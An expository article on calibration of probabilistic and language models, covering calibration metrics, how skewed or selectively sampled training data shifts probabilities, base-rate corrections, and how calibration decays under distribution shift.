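# Does unrepresentative training data limit a model's calibration, and can reinforcement learning escape that limit?

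## What calibration means and which questions it is measured on

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a weather service is calibrated, rain falls on 70% of the days for which it gave a 70% chance of rain. The same standard applies to a model that attaches a probability to a diagnosis, or to its own answer in an exam. Such models learn their probabilities from data, and the classical argument is that a model fitted to a sample in which some outcome is too common will overestimate that outcome's probability wherever people use the model. Several experiments since 2025 seem to contradict this. Researchers used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to make language models report accurate confidence on one kind of checkable question, and the models often became better calibrated on kinds that the training had left out.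 Whether unrepresentative data limits calibration, and whether reinforcement learning can escape that limit, depends largely on which cases the frequencies come from, a detail that everyday use of the word "calibration" leaves unspecified.

### Calibration over a population

Let X be an input, let Y be 1 if the event in question happens and 0 if it does not, and let f(X) be the probability that the model gives. The model is calibrated if, for every value p that it gives,

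E[Y | f(X) = p] = p.

A model is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gave probability p, the event happened in a share p of them. The E stands for an average over cases, so the condition is undefined until someone specifies which cases. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) includes the population in the definition and adds that one set of scores cannot in general be calibrated to several different populations at once.

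A model's measured calibration can depend on which questions it is tested on. For example, a model might answer two types of question and state a confidence of 0.8 on all of them, but get 90% of type A right and 60% of type B.

| Share of type A | Right answers overall | Stated confidence | Error in the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 80% | 0.1 too low |
| Two thirds | 80% | 80% | None |
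| One third | 70% | 80% | 0.1 too high |
| None | 60% | 80% | 0.2 too high |

The model is the same in every row, and only the mixture of questions changes. Its calibration depends on the mixture because it gives the same confidence to both types of question, although its accuracy on them differs. A second model that gave 0.9 on type A and 0.6 on type B would be calibrated in all four rows.

Real benchmarks have the same structure. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 commercial language models on 200 multiple-choice questions, 50 in each of four categories. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from well-known books, but slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Its average error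 over the whole benchmark therefore depends on the choice to write 50 questions for each category.

*what is calibration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that measured calibration also depends on how the tester divides the same knowledge into questions. Suppose a computer picks a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and a forecaster correctly gives probability 0.70 to "it is below 0.70", 0.71 to "it is below 0.71", and so on. Nearly all the claims rated around 0.7 will turn out true together or false together, so the forecaster will look badly calibrated. If the tester instead asks whether each decimal digit of the number is in each possible set of seven digits, the forecaster will give every claim probability 0.70. Exactly 70% of those claims are true whatever the number is, so the forecaster will look perfectly calibrated despite knowing no more than before.

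### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Calibration is also a weak requirement. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, points out that a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day satisfies it. If f(X) always equals E[Y], all cases fall into one group, and the event happens in a share E[Y] of them. This forecast doesn't help anyone decide which day to carry an umbrella because it lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to those where it does not. For a model that rates its own answers, discrimination means telling the right answers from the wrong ones.

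The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the cases into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

A model that always states its average accuracy has an ECE of zero. The first model in the example also has an ECE of zero when two thirds of the questions are of type A. It is miscalibrated on both types, but the errors fall in the same bin and cancel. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, add that ECE depends on the choice of bins and that the usual estimates of it are statistically biased. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of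 Classification Metrics*, proposes replacing ECE with a calibration loss derived from the scoring rules described below.

The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Only the order of the confidences matters, so halving them all would make a calibrated model underconfident without changing its AUROC. If two thirds of the questions are type A, the model that states 0.8 throughout has an AUROC of 0.5, and the one that states 0.9 and 0.6 has an AUROC of about 0.71.

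The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean of (q − Y)², where q is the stated probability, and lower is better. In the same mixture the first model scores 0.16 and the second 0.14. Its great merit is that it is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she actually holds, and strictly proper if every other statement does worse. For the Brier score the proof is short. If the event has probability p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

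p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on q, so the expected loss is smallest only when q = p. Many reasonable-looking rules lack this property. Under the absolute error |q − Y|, a forecaster who believes 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.7 − 0.4q, which is smallest when they claim certainty by reporting q = 1.

The term p(1 − p) remains even when the forecast equals the true probability p. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.09 for an event with probability 0.9, so even an ideal forecaster gets worse Brier scores on harder questions. For this reason, Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

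Both terms can be seen in weather forecasts, for which the score was invented. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, used ten forecasts from a period in which it rained three times. The forecaster scored 0.095 on today's form of the score, which is half of Brier's. Forecasting a probability of 0.3 every time would have scored 0.21. Forecasting 0.2 every time, as a climate record from other days might suggest, would have scored 0.22. The difference of 0.01 is (0.3 − 0.2)², the penalty for using a base rate from the wrong population.

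Calibration is also separate from accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that a network's miscalibration could grow even as it made fewer classification errors. In *ConfidenceBench*, the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, answered 82.7% of the questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question answered 70.5% correctly and scored 0.105. *ConfidenceBench* treats low Brier scores as good calibration, but the score also rewards correct answers. Someone who was right 82.7% of the time and always stated 82.7% confidence would score 0.143. At 70.5%, the score would be 0.208. The volunteer's judgements of when to be more or less confident therefore cut their score by about half, and Gemini's cut its score by a little over a quarter.

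### Events in the world and the model's own answers

A stated probability can refer to two different things, one of which is the probability of an event in the world. For example, Cruz and colleagues gave language models facts about respondents to a US census survey, such as age and sex, and asked whether the person's income was above $50,000. People with identical entries have different incomes, so even the best possible model would often have to give a middling probability.

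Most recent work on language models concerns the other kind, the probability that the model's own answer is right. Asked for 952 − 55, a model might answer 897 and give a 61% probability that this is correct. Here Y is 1 if the answer is correct, so Y depends on the model as well as the question. Once the model has answered, the answer is either right or wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a probability strictly between 0 and 1 still makes sense, because a predictor with limited information or computing power can be uncertain which it is.

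Two models answering the same questions may therefore need different confidences, and a model needs new ones after it improves. Human confidence is also a poor guide to how confident a model should be. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, observed that GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, beat most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse than them at multiplying three small numbers. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) classes a model's confidence as a description of its own behaviour, but acknowledges that checking it requires correct answers from an outside source.

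Data can therefore be unrepresentative in two ways. If the model is predicting events in the world, the sample may contain the event too often or too rarely. If the model is judging its own answers, the sample may not reflect how often that model errs on the questions it will be asked, even if every fact in the sample is correct.

### Three kinds of training

In supervised learning, the training data pairs each input with the desired output, and an algorithm adjusts the model to reduce its average error over those pairs. When the error measure is a proper scoring rule, this pulls the model's probabilities toward the frequencies in the sample, including any bias the sample has. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 this way to state its confidence, using its own answers to about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. Each answer was labelled with GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem, and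 the median accuracy was 21%. They then tested the model on questions with several correct answers, where its median accuracy was 65%. The stated confidences had a mean squared error of 0.22, against 0.34 for always giving the single confidence that best fit the training set, so some of what the model learned transferred to the new questions. The stated confidences were also too low, as expected after training on harder problems.

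Pretraining is the first and largest stage in building a language model. The model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text from the tokens before it. Its error is measured by the logarithmic score, −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the actual token. This is also a proper scoring rule. A model with only this training is called a base model. Developers usually then train it to follow instructions.

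In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, so it needs no example answers to copy. Each answer receives a reward, and the algorithm makes answers with higher rewards more likely. For mathematics or programming, the reward often comes from a verifier, a program that checks the result and gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues point out that a lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. They add a Brier term to the reward so that it also depends on the model's stated confidence.

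### Reading a language model's confidence

Token probabilities are the most direct source of a language model's confidence. On a multiple-choice question the answer is a single letter, so the probabilities of A, B, C and D can be used directly as a forecast. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found these forecasts well calibrated in their largest models, provided the questions had a suitable format. Confidence in longer answers is harder to measure because the probability of a string depends partly on its wording. For example, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" make the same claim but can have different probabilities.

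Sampling measures a model's confidence in an answer regardless of how the answer is worded. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) have a model answer the same question many times, use a second model to reduce each reply to a short answer, and count how often each answer appears. If 70% of the replies amount to "Paris", the model's confidence in "Paris" is 0.7. This method takes many runs per question, and it measures how consistently the model answers, which may differ from how often it is right.

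Researchers can also ask a model to write a probability as part of its answer, which is called verbalized confidence. Lin and colleagues were the first to show that a model could learn to give calibrated probabilities this way. The method works with commercial systems that hide their token probabilities, and the stated probability is the number that a user sees. Developers seldom report on verbalized confidence, or on calibration of any kind. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public documentation of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures.

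The three readings can differ for the same model. Cruz and colleagues found that token probabilities from instruction-tuned models gave overconfident forecasts about survey respondents. Asking the same models to state a probability gave much better calibration but slightly worse discrimination.

Even for a single answer, a model's token confidence depends on the text that precedes the answer when the probability is computed. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, varied only that text while holding fixed the answers of five open models on four datasets. Average token confidence was 0.149 after the bare question, with an AUROC of 0.568, and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, with an AUROC of 0.757. Verbalized confidence for the same answers had an AUROC between the two, at 0.702. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the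 text reversed whether token or verbalized confidence looked better calibrated by ECE.

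## How a skewed sample shifts a supervised model's probabilities

A supervised model reproduces the frequencies in its training sample because those frequencies minimize its error on that sample. If the sample is drawn at random from the target population, its frequencies match the population's, apart from chance variation. Otherwise, the error in the model's probabilities depends on how the cases were selected. Some kinds of selection cause no error, others cause error that a short formula can remove, and still others cause error that remains however much data the same source supplies.

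### Fitting a model to its sample

Take all the training cases with the same input x, and let p be the share of them in which the event happened, so that p = P_train(Y = 1 | x). If the model gives these cases probability q, its average log loss on them is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

The slope of this expression in q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the loss is smallest at q = p. Squared error, the basis of the Brier score, is also smallest at q = p.

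The loss over the whole sample is the average of these losses, with each input weighted by how often it occurs:

total loss = Σ P_train(x) × (loss at x).

A flexible model, one that can set its output at each input independently, can minimize every term at once. It then outputs P_train(Y = 1 | x) everywhere, whatever the weights P_train(x) are. The model is therefore calibrated to its sample, regardless of the frequencies in other populations.

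Real models only approximate this ideal. Few training cases have identical inputs, so a model has to pool similar ones, and training may stop short of the minimum. A weaker property still holds exactly for some simple models, such as logistic regression, which makes the logarithm of the odds a linear function of the inputs. If a logistic regression includes a constant term, its average output over the training sample equals the share of events there, so a sample with 50% positives produces an average output of 0.5. This isn't guaranteed for other classifiers. In *Finding rare objects and building pure samples*, Bailer-Jones, Smith and colleagues (2008) describe a classifier that picks out quasars, the bright cores of distant galaxies, in data from the Gaia space telescope. They warn that the base rate implicit in a neural network or a support vector machine generally differs from the class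 shares in its training data. They estimate this base rate by averaging the model's outputs over test cases with the same class mix as the training data.

### How selection changes the odds

Suppose that the sample comes from the target population but that some cases are more likely to enter it than others. Let S = 1 for a case that enters. Bayes' rule then relates the odds in the sample to the odds in the population:

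P(Y=1 | x, S=1) / P(Y=0 | x, S=1) = [P(Y=1 | x) / P(Y=0 | x)] × [P(S=1 | x, Y=1) / P(S=1 | x, Y=0)].

Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence, so a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9. The last factor is the ratio of the inclusion rate for cases with the event to the rate for cases without it, at the same input. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, sorts biased samples by what selection depends on. The ratio is 1 when selection depends only on the inputs, is constant when it depends only on the outcome, and can vary with the input when it depends on both.

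### Selection on inputs

A health study might recruit mostly young people but choose at random within each age group. This skews the sample's mix of ages but not the risk at each age. A flexible model that has age among its inputs still learns the correct probabilities, because P(Y | x) is the same in the sample as in the population.

Zadrozny illustrated this with 1,000 simulated points whose outcomes followed a logistic curve. She then kept each point with a probability that rose with x. Few points remained at low values of x, but logistic regression recovered the same curve. She also used Adult, a set of census records, and made people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training sample as older people. The test data kept its original mix of ages. The bias caused extra classification errors in logistic regression, but these shrank as the training sample grew.

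This result holds only if every kind of input has some chance of entering the sample. Where that chance is small, the estimates are less precise, and where it is zero, the model can only extrapolate.

It also requires a model that can fit P(Y | x) everywhere, and covariate shift can badly hurt a model that cannot. A model that is too simple can reduce its errors at some inputs only by making errors at others. Training weights each input by P_train(x), so a different mixture of inputs produces a different model. For example, the earlier model stated one confidence for both type A questions, of which it got 90% right, and type B questions, of which it got 60% right. The confidence that minimizes its loss is 0.8 if two thirds of its training questions are type A, but 0.7 if only one third are. If it is trained on the second mixture and then used on the first, its confidence will be too low.

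Zadrozny found that naive Bayes, a classifier that treats input features as independent within each class, had a higher error rate when she gave it more of the biased data.

The usual remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies each training case's loss by P_target(x) / P_train(x). Errors on inputs that are common in the target population then count for more in the fit. Estimating the weights requires target cases but not their labels. However, a few cases with very large weights can dominate the fit and make it unstable.

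Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, measured both effects on data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They trained models on 90,000 participants to predict who smoked and tested them on 9,000 others, sometimes with a different distribution of ages. When the ages differed, reweighting improved the predictions of a linear model but worsened those of gradient boosting, a flexible method that combines many decision trees. Gradient boosting still did better than the linear model, with or without a shift in ages. Another remedy, removing from the features everything that age could predict, made predictions worse in every configuration because it also removed information about smoking.

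### Selection on outcomes

In a case-control study, researchers recruit people by outcome, for example 500 with a disease and 500 without it. If 1% of the population has the disease, a sick person is 99 times as likely to enter the study as a healthy one. The odds of disease are therefore 99 times as high in the sample as in the population, whatever the person's age, symptoms or test results.

This is a base-rate shift, and dividing by the same constant undoes it. The constant is the odds of the event in the training sample as a whole divided by its odds in the target population. If π_train and π are the two base rates, the correction is

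target odds = model's odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π_train / (1 − π_train)].

Suppose a model trained on data with 50% positives gives a case a probability of 0.90, but only 1% of cases in the target population are positive. The model's odds are 9, and the base odds are 1 in the training data and 1/99 in the target population. Multiplying the model's odds by the ratio of target to training base odds gives corrected odds of 1/11, which is a probability of 1/12, or about 0.083.

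Counting cases gives the same numbers. Suppose a test result occurs in 9% of positives and 1% of negatives. A balanced sample of 10,000 contains 450 positives and 50 negatives with that result, so 90% of the cases with it are positive. A sample of 10,000 from the target population contains 9 positives and 99 negatives with that result, so only 8.3% are positive. The result is equally informative in both samples, but the target population has far more negatives, which produce more false positives.

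| Output of a model trained on 50% positives | Correct probability if 10% are positive | Correct probability if 1% are positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.083 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the two-class formula as a theorem about true probabilities, which means that it holds for any learning method whose outputs were correct at the old base rate. With more than two classes, the same reasoning multiplies each class's probability by its new base rate over its old one and rescales the results to add up to 1. In symbols, as Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, write it,

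P(class i | x) = (π_i / π_train,i) P_train(class i | x) / Σ_j (π_j / π_train,j) P_train(class j | x).

With two classes, correcting for a wrong base rate multiplies every case's odds by the same number, so it doesn't change the order of the cases. A wrong base rate can therefore ruin a model's calibration without changing its AUROC.

Researchers often skew their samples on purpose because the error is easy to remove. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, King and Zeng (2001) study wars between states. Their data has one record for each pair of countries in each year since the Second World War, and only 1,042 of the 303,814 records (0.34%) are of wars. Most of the others are of pairs like Burkina Faso and St. Lucia, which have little to do with each other. King and Zeng recommend collecting every war and only a small random sample of the peaceful records, which can save up to 99% of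 the variable cost of collecting data.

For logistic regression, the correction then changes only the constant term. If τ is the share of events in the population and ȳ their share in the sample, King and Zeng subtract

ln[((1 − τ) / τ) × (ȳ / (1 − ȳ))].

With equal numbers of wars and peaceful records, this is about 5.7, so if the uncorrected model gives a pair of countries a 90% chance of war, the corrected chance should be 3%. King and Zeng also describe weighting the training cases instead, by τ/ȳ for events and (1 − τ)/(1 − ȳ) for the rest. Weighting uses the data slightly less efficiently if the model has the right form, but it can do better if the model is too simple.

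Rare events cause a separate problem, even in a random sample. King and Zeng show that logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of such events because the sample contains so few of them. In a simplified model with n cases and average event probability π̄, the error in the constant term is approximately (π̄ − 0.5) / (nπ̄(1 − π̄)). With 1,000 cases, of which about 10 are events, the error is about −0.05, which makes the odds about 5% too low. With 500 events, it is zero. This error shrinks as the sample grows, whereas the error from selecting on outcomes stays the same size.

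In *Learning When Training Data are Costly*, Weiss and Provost (2003) tested how the mixture of classes affects a model when the number of training cases is limited. They used 26 data sets in which the rarer class made up between 3.9% and 49.9% of cases. They trained decision trees on each, which sort cases into groups by a series of tests on the inputs and give each group its own probability. They kept the training set size fixed, varied the share of the rarer class from 2% to 95%, and always tested on the natural mixture.

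For trees trained on equal numbers of both classes, correcting the probabilities for the natural base rate gave a relative reduction in error rate of 10.6%, and it made the result worse on only one of the 26 data sets. With the correction, training on the natural mixture generally gave good error rates, while training on a balanced mixture gave good AUROC. A representative sample is therefore not always the best one to learn from. If a class makes up 4% of a population, a representative sample of 1,000 contains only 40 examples of it, while a balanced sample of the same size gives the model 500 to learn from.

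Elkan, by contrast, argued that changing the class proportions has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree learners, and recommended training on the data as given. The two positions are compatible. Elkan was mainly considering duplicating or deleting existing cases, which adds no information about the rare class. Weiss and Provost asked which cases to collect or keep under a fixed budget.

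### Estimating an unknown base rate

The correction needs the target base rate, which may be unknown when a model goes to a new hospital or country. Saerens and colleagues devised a way to estimate it from unlabeled target cases, using an expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm. It has four steps:

1. Take the training base rate as the first estimate.
2. Correct the model's output for every target case as if the current estimate were true.
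3. Average the corrected outputs, and take that average as the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose 90% of positives and 10% of negatives have a certain symptom. A model trained on a sample with 50% positives outputs 0.9 for cases with the symptom and 0.1 for all others. In a target population with 10% positives, 18% of cases have the symptom. The only information the algorithm has about this population is that 18% of the model's outputs are 0.9 and 82% are 0.1.

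| Current estimate of the base rate | 0.9 becomes | 0.1 becomes | Average, used as the next estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.244 |
| 0.244 | 0.744 | 0.035 | 0.162 |
| 0.162 | 0.636 | 0.021 | 0.132 |
| 0.132 | 0.577 | 0.017 | 0.117 |
| 0.100 (final value) | 0.500 | 0.012 | 0.100 |

The procedure does not retrain the model. Each round makes the observed data at least as likely under the estimated base rate as in the round before. The estimate and the outputs converge to the true base rate and the correct probabilities, respectively.

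Saerens and colleagues tested it on artificial data with 20 features, training a small neural network on 500 cases from each class. When the true base rate in the target data was 20%, the average estimate over ten runs was 21.4%. When it was 10%, the estimate was 14.7%. Classification accuracy in the 10% condition rose from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that the true base rate would have given. The probabilities were still somewhat off. With an estimate of 14.7%, an output of 0.90 becomes 0.61 instead of the correct 0.50.

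An older method estimates the base rate from the model's known error rates. In the two-output example, the model labels 90% of positives and 10% of negatives as positive, and it labels 18% of the target cases as positive. The base rate π must satisfy 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.18, which gives π = 0.1. This method was less accurate than EM in the tests by Saerens and colleagues, with an average estimate of 18.1% when the true rate was 10%. Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, note that it can produce impossible answers in small samples. If a model with 80% accuracy on each class labels every target case positive, the estimated base rate is 4/3. They propose a version that rules out such values, and it did better than EM in most of their tests.

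EM needs the model's initial probabilities to be accurate. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* popularized temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's raw scores by one constant to make it less overconfident. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that networks scaled this way still systematically gave some classes too much probability on average, and recommended an additional adjustment for each class. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere's method in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) requires only that the most probable class for each case be right. It starts from the class shares among the model's most confident predictions, then corrects the remaining cases one at a time, from most to least confident, updating the shares after each. Its estimates were consistently better than EM's on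 two standard image datasets.

All these methods also assume that only the base rate has changed. Positives in the target population must look like positives in the training sample, and the same must hold for negatives. The assumption fails if, for example, a disease becomes more common but milder. For a model's confidence in its own answers, the assumption would be that right answers look the same on new questions as on old ones, and that wrong answers also look the same on both.

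Unlabeled data cannot confirm that the base rate has changed. In the two-output example, the algorithm attributed the low share of cases with the symptom to a low base rate. Another possible explanation is a covariate shift, in which the symptom is rarer in the target population but indicates the same probability of a positive case as before. The original outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 would then still be correct, and 24.4% of cases would be positive. Both explanations fit the unlabeled data perfectly. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, makes the general point that choosing between the two requires a further assumption, for example about causes. A base-rate shift is the more natural model when the class causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, and a covariate shift is more natural when the features cause the class, as smoking causes disease.

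About a hundred randomly chosen target cases with known outcomes would usually be enough to distinguish a base rate of 10% from one of 24%. Without those labels, the wrong choice of method can give inaccurate estimates. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, tested methods for estimating class shares under several kinds of shift. Many that coped well with a base-rate shift failed under other kinds, and none was robust to every kind they simulated. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) relaxes the base-rate-shift assumption by adapting EM to base rates that change by different amounts for different values of some features, such as age.

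Knowing the target base rate is useful even when the kind of shift is unknown. *Shift Happens* (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2021) describes adjustments that make a model's average output equal the known base rate and are guaranteed to reduce the loss whatever the shift. For the Brier score, adding the same constant c to every output is enough. If c is the base rate minus the average output, the score falls by exactly c². In the two-output example with 10% positives, c is 0.10 − 0.244 = −0.144, and the Brier score falls from 0.090 to 0.069. The full correction for a base-rate shift would bring it to 0.055. Adding a constant can also produce negative probabilities, here −0.044 for cases without the symptom, so Heiser and colleagues developed versions that stay between 0 and 1.

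### Selection on inputs and outcomes together

When selection depends on both the input and the outcome, the ratio between the inclusion rates of cases with and without the event can vary from one input to the next. Suppose the event happened in half of the sampled cases with a certain input. If both outcomes were equally likely to enter the sample, the true probability is 0.5. If cases with the event were nine times as likely to enter, it is 0.1. If they were one-ninth as likely, it is 0.9. The sample would look the same in all three situations, and a larger sample would only estimate the sampled rate of 50% more precisely.

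Such selection can occur by accident. King and Zeng give the example of a study that takes its liver cancer patients from a local hospital and its healthy participants from the general population. The patients had all sought care, found the right specialist and had the right tests, so a model trained on this data could mistake signs of access to medicine for signs of cancer. King and Zeng suggest choosing the healthy participants from people who had the same test and turned out not to have the disease. The results would then be valid, but only for people who seek care for similar symptoms.

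A variable missing from the model's inputs can have the same effect. Dockès and colleagues simulated a model that estimates tumour size from a scan. The image value was the sum of the tumour's volume, the contrast agent dose and some noise, and patients with low doses were less likely to enter the data. A given image value therefore tended to come from a smaller tumour and a higher dose in the sample than in the population. Selection changed the relation between the image and the tumour even though it did not depend directly on tumour size.

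If the model had received the dose as an input, selection would have depended only on the inputs and been harmless. Zadrozny advises including every variable that affects selection, even those with no direct effect on the outcome. For data on a drug's side effects, these would be whatever doctors considered when deciding whom to treat. If these variables are unavailable, testing on a second dataset may not reveal the problem. Dockès and colleagues note that patients with severe symptoms may be hard to recruit for any study, which would distort all the datasets in the same way.

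Text is an extreme case of a skewed sample, because an event appears in it only if someone chooses to write about it. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, counted words for human actions in a very large collection of text. "Murdered" appeared about 2.8 million times and "blinked" about 390,000 times. Taken as frequencies, these counts would imply that murders are about seven times as common as blinks, although people blink thousands of times a day.

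This discrepancy is called reporting bias. Here, the inclusion rate in the selection equation is the chance that someone reports an event, which varies with how surprising or important the event is, who was present and who the readers are. No single constant can correct for this bias, and the text does not record the events that went unmentioned. A model that minimizes log loss on text learns how often people write things, which is the right target for predicting text but can be a poor guide to how often things happen. But text also states some frequencies directly, so a language model can learn that blinking is common from a medical article's figure for blinks per minute, even if text rarely mentions anyone blinking.

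## When calibration carries over to a population that was not sampled

Correcting a skewed sample by formula requires knowing how the sample was selected. After a model is deployed, its data often changes in ways nobody described in advance, for example because of a new hospital, a different camera or unusual weather. Calibration usually gets worse after such changes, and adjusting the model on familiar data does little to prevent this. Calibration does provably carry over under some conditions, which depend more on how varied the training data is than on how closely it resembles the target population.

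### How far calibration decays

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained classifiers on ordinary data and tested them on increasingly altered versions of it. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. In Criteo, a record of which online advertisements people clicked, they replaced a growing share of the categorical entries with random ones to roughly imitate categories that come and go over time.

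They compared uncorrected networks with several remedies, including temperature scaling and ensembles. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by a single constant. The ensembles averaged the outputs of ten networks trained from different random starting points. The table gives the median ECE over the altered versions of each dataset, with the 75th percentile in brackets.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
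|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 0.127 (0.288) | 0.049 (0.180) | 0.037 (0.110) |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 0.102 (0.164) | 0.072 (0.129) | 0.032 (0.053) |
| Criteo (advertisement clicks) | 0.097 (0.135) | 0.113 (0.149) | 0.100 (0.141) |

With every method, accuracy and the quality of the probabilities fell as the shift grew. Temperature scaling helped with photographs, but a quarter of the distorted CIFAR-10 sets still had an ECE of at least 0.18. On Criteo, temperature scaling was worse than no correction. Most methods also confidently classified images that belonged to none of the classes.

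Newer image models stay better calibrated under shift than older ones. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured 180 models from 16 families. Calibration still decayed under distortion, but more slowly in vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, which lack the local filters of older image networks. Larger models also kept their calibration better under shift, although they were slightly worse calibrated on clean images. The number of pretraining images had no consistent effect. One network had an ECE of 0.0185 on clean images whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. The families that were best calibrated on ordinary photographs also tended to be best calibrated on several unusual sets, such as drawings and sculptures, so Minderer and colleagues thought it reasonable to hope that good calibration would generally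 carry over to unanticipated data.

A recent study of satellite images gives less reason for that hope. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Eight had been pretrained on satellite or aerial images and seven on everyday photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. The researchers left the encoders unchanged, trained a simple linear classifier on top of each, and then added synthetic clouds to the test images at five levels of severity.

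On clear images, average accuracy was 84% and average ECE was below 0.04 for both the encoders pretrained on satellite images and those pretrained on everyday photographs. At the middle cloud level, accuracy fell to 34%, and ECE rose to 0.400 for the satellite encoders and 0.241 for the photograph encoders, almost always because the models were overconfident. Temperature scaling fitted on 400 clear images did not reduce these errors, which were 0.403 and 0.251 afterward. Simulated sensor noise did more damage than clouds, and motion blur did much less.

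The encoders that were best calibrated on clear images were not reliably the best calibrated on cloudy ones. The rank correlation was only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. This need not contradict Minderer and colleagues. Their models ranged from a 2012 network to the best of 2021, whereas the satellite encoders had similar calibration on clear images, so there were only small differences to rank.

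Clouds also worsened discrimination. On clear images, accuracy rose when the model declined to answer the 10% of cases it was least confident about. This benefit shrank towards zero as the clouds thickened, because the model was confident in many of its wrong answers.

Ensembles helped less here than in the tests by Ovadia and colleagues. One likely reason is that Lehmann and colleagues trained only five linear classifiers on the same frozen encoder. If clouds distort the encoder's output, all five receive the same distorted input. A Gaussian-process classifier, designed to be less certain far from its training data, roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

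### Why temperature scaling does not follow the shift

A neural classifier gives each class i a raw score z_i and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling inserts a constant T, the temperature, into that conversion:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

A temperature T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 spreads them apart. The order of the classes stays the same, so the model gives the same answers with different confidence. Developers choose the T that minimizes log loss on labelled cases held out from training.

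With two classes, a temperature of T raises the odds to the power 1/T. Suppose that when a network gives a held-out case a probability of 0.99, it is right only 91% of the time. The odds at 0.99 are 99, and a temperature of 2 turns them into √99, or about 9.9, which corresponds to the correct probability of 0.91.

If the network still outputs 0.99 under new conditions but is right only 60% of the time, the formula will still convert 0.99 to 0.91, which is now 31 percentage points too high. The correct temperature would be about 11. Developers could choose a new temperature using labelled cases from the new conditions, but the old cases contain no information about the change.

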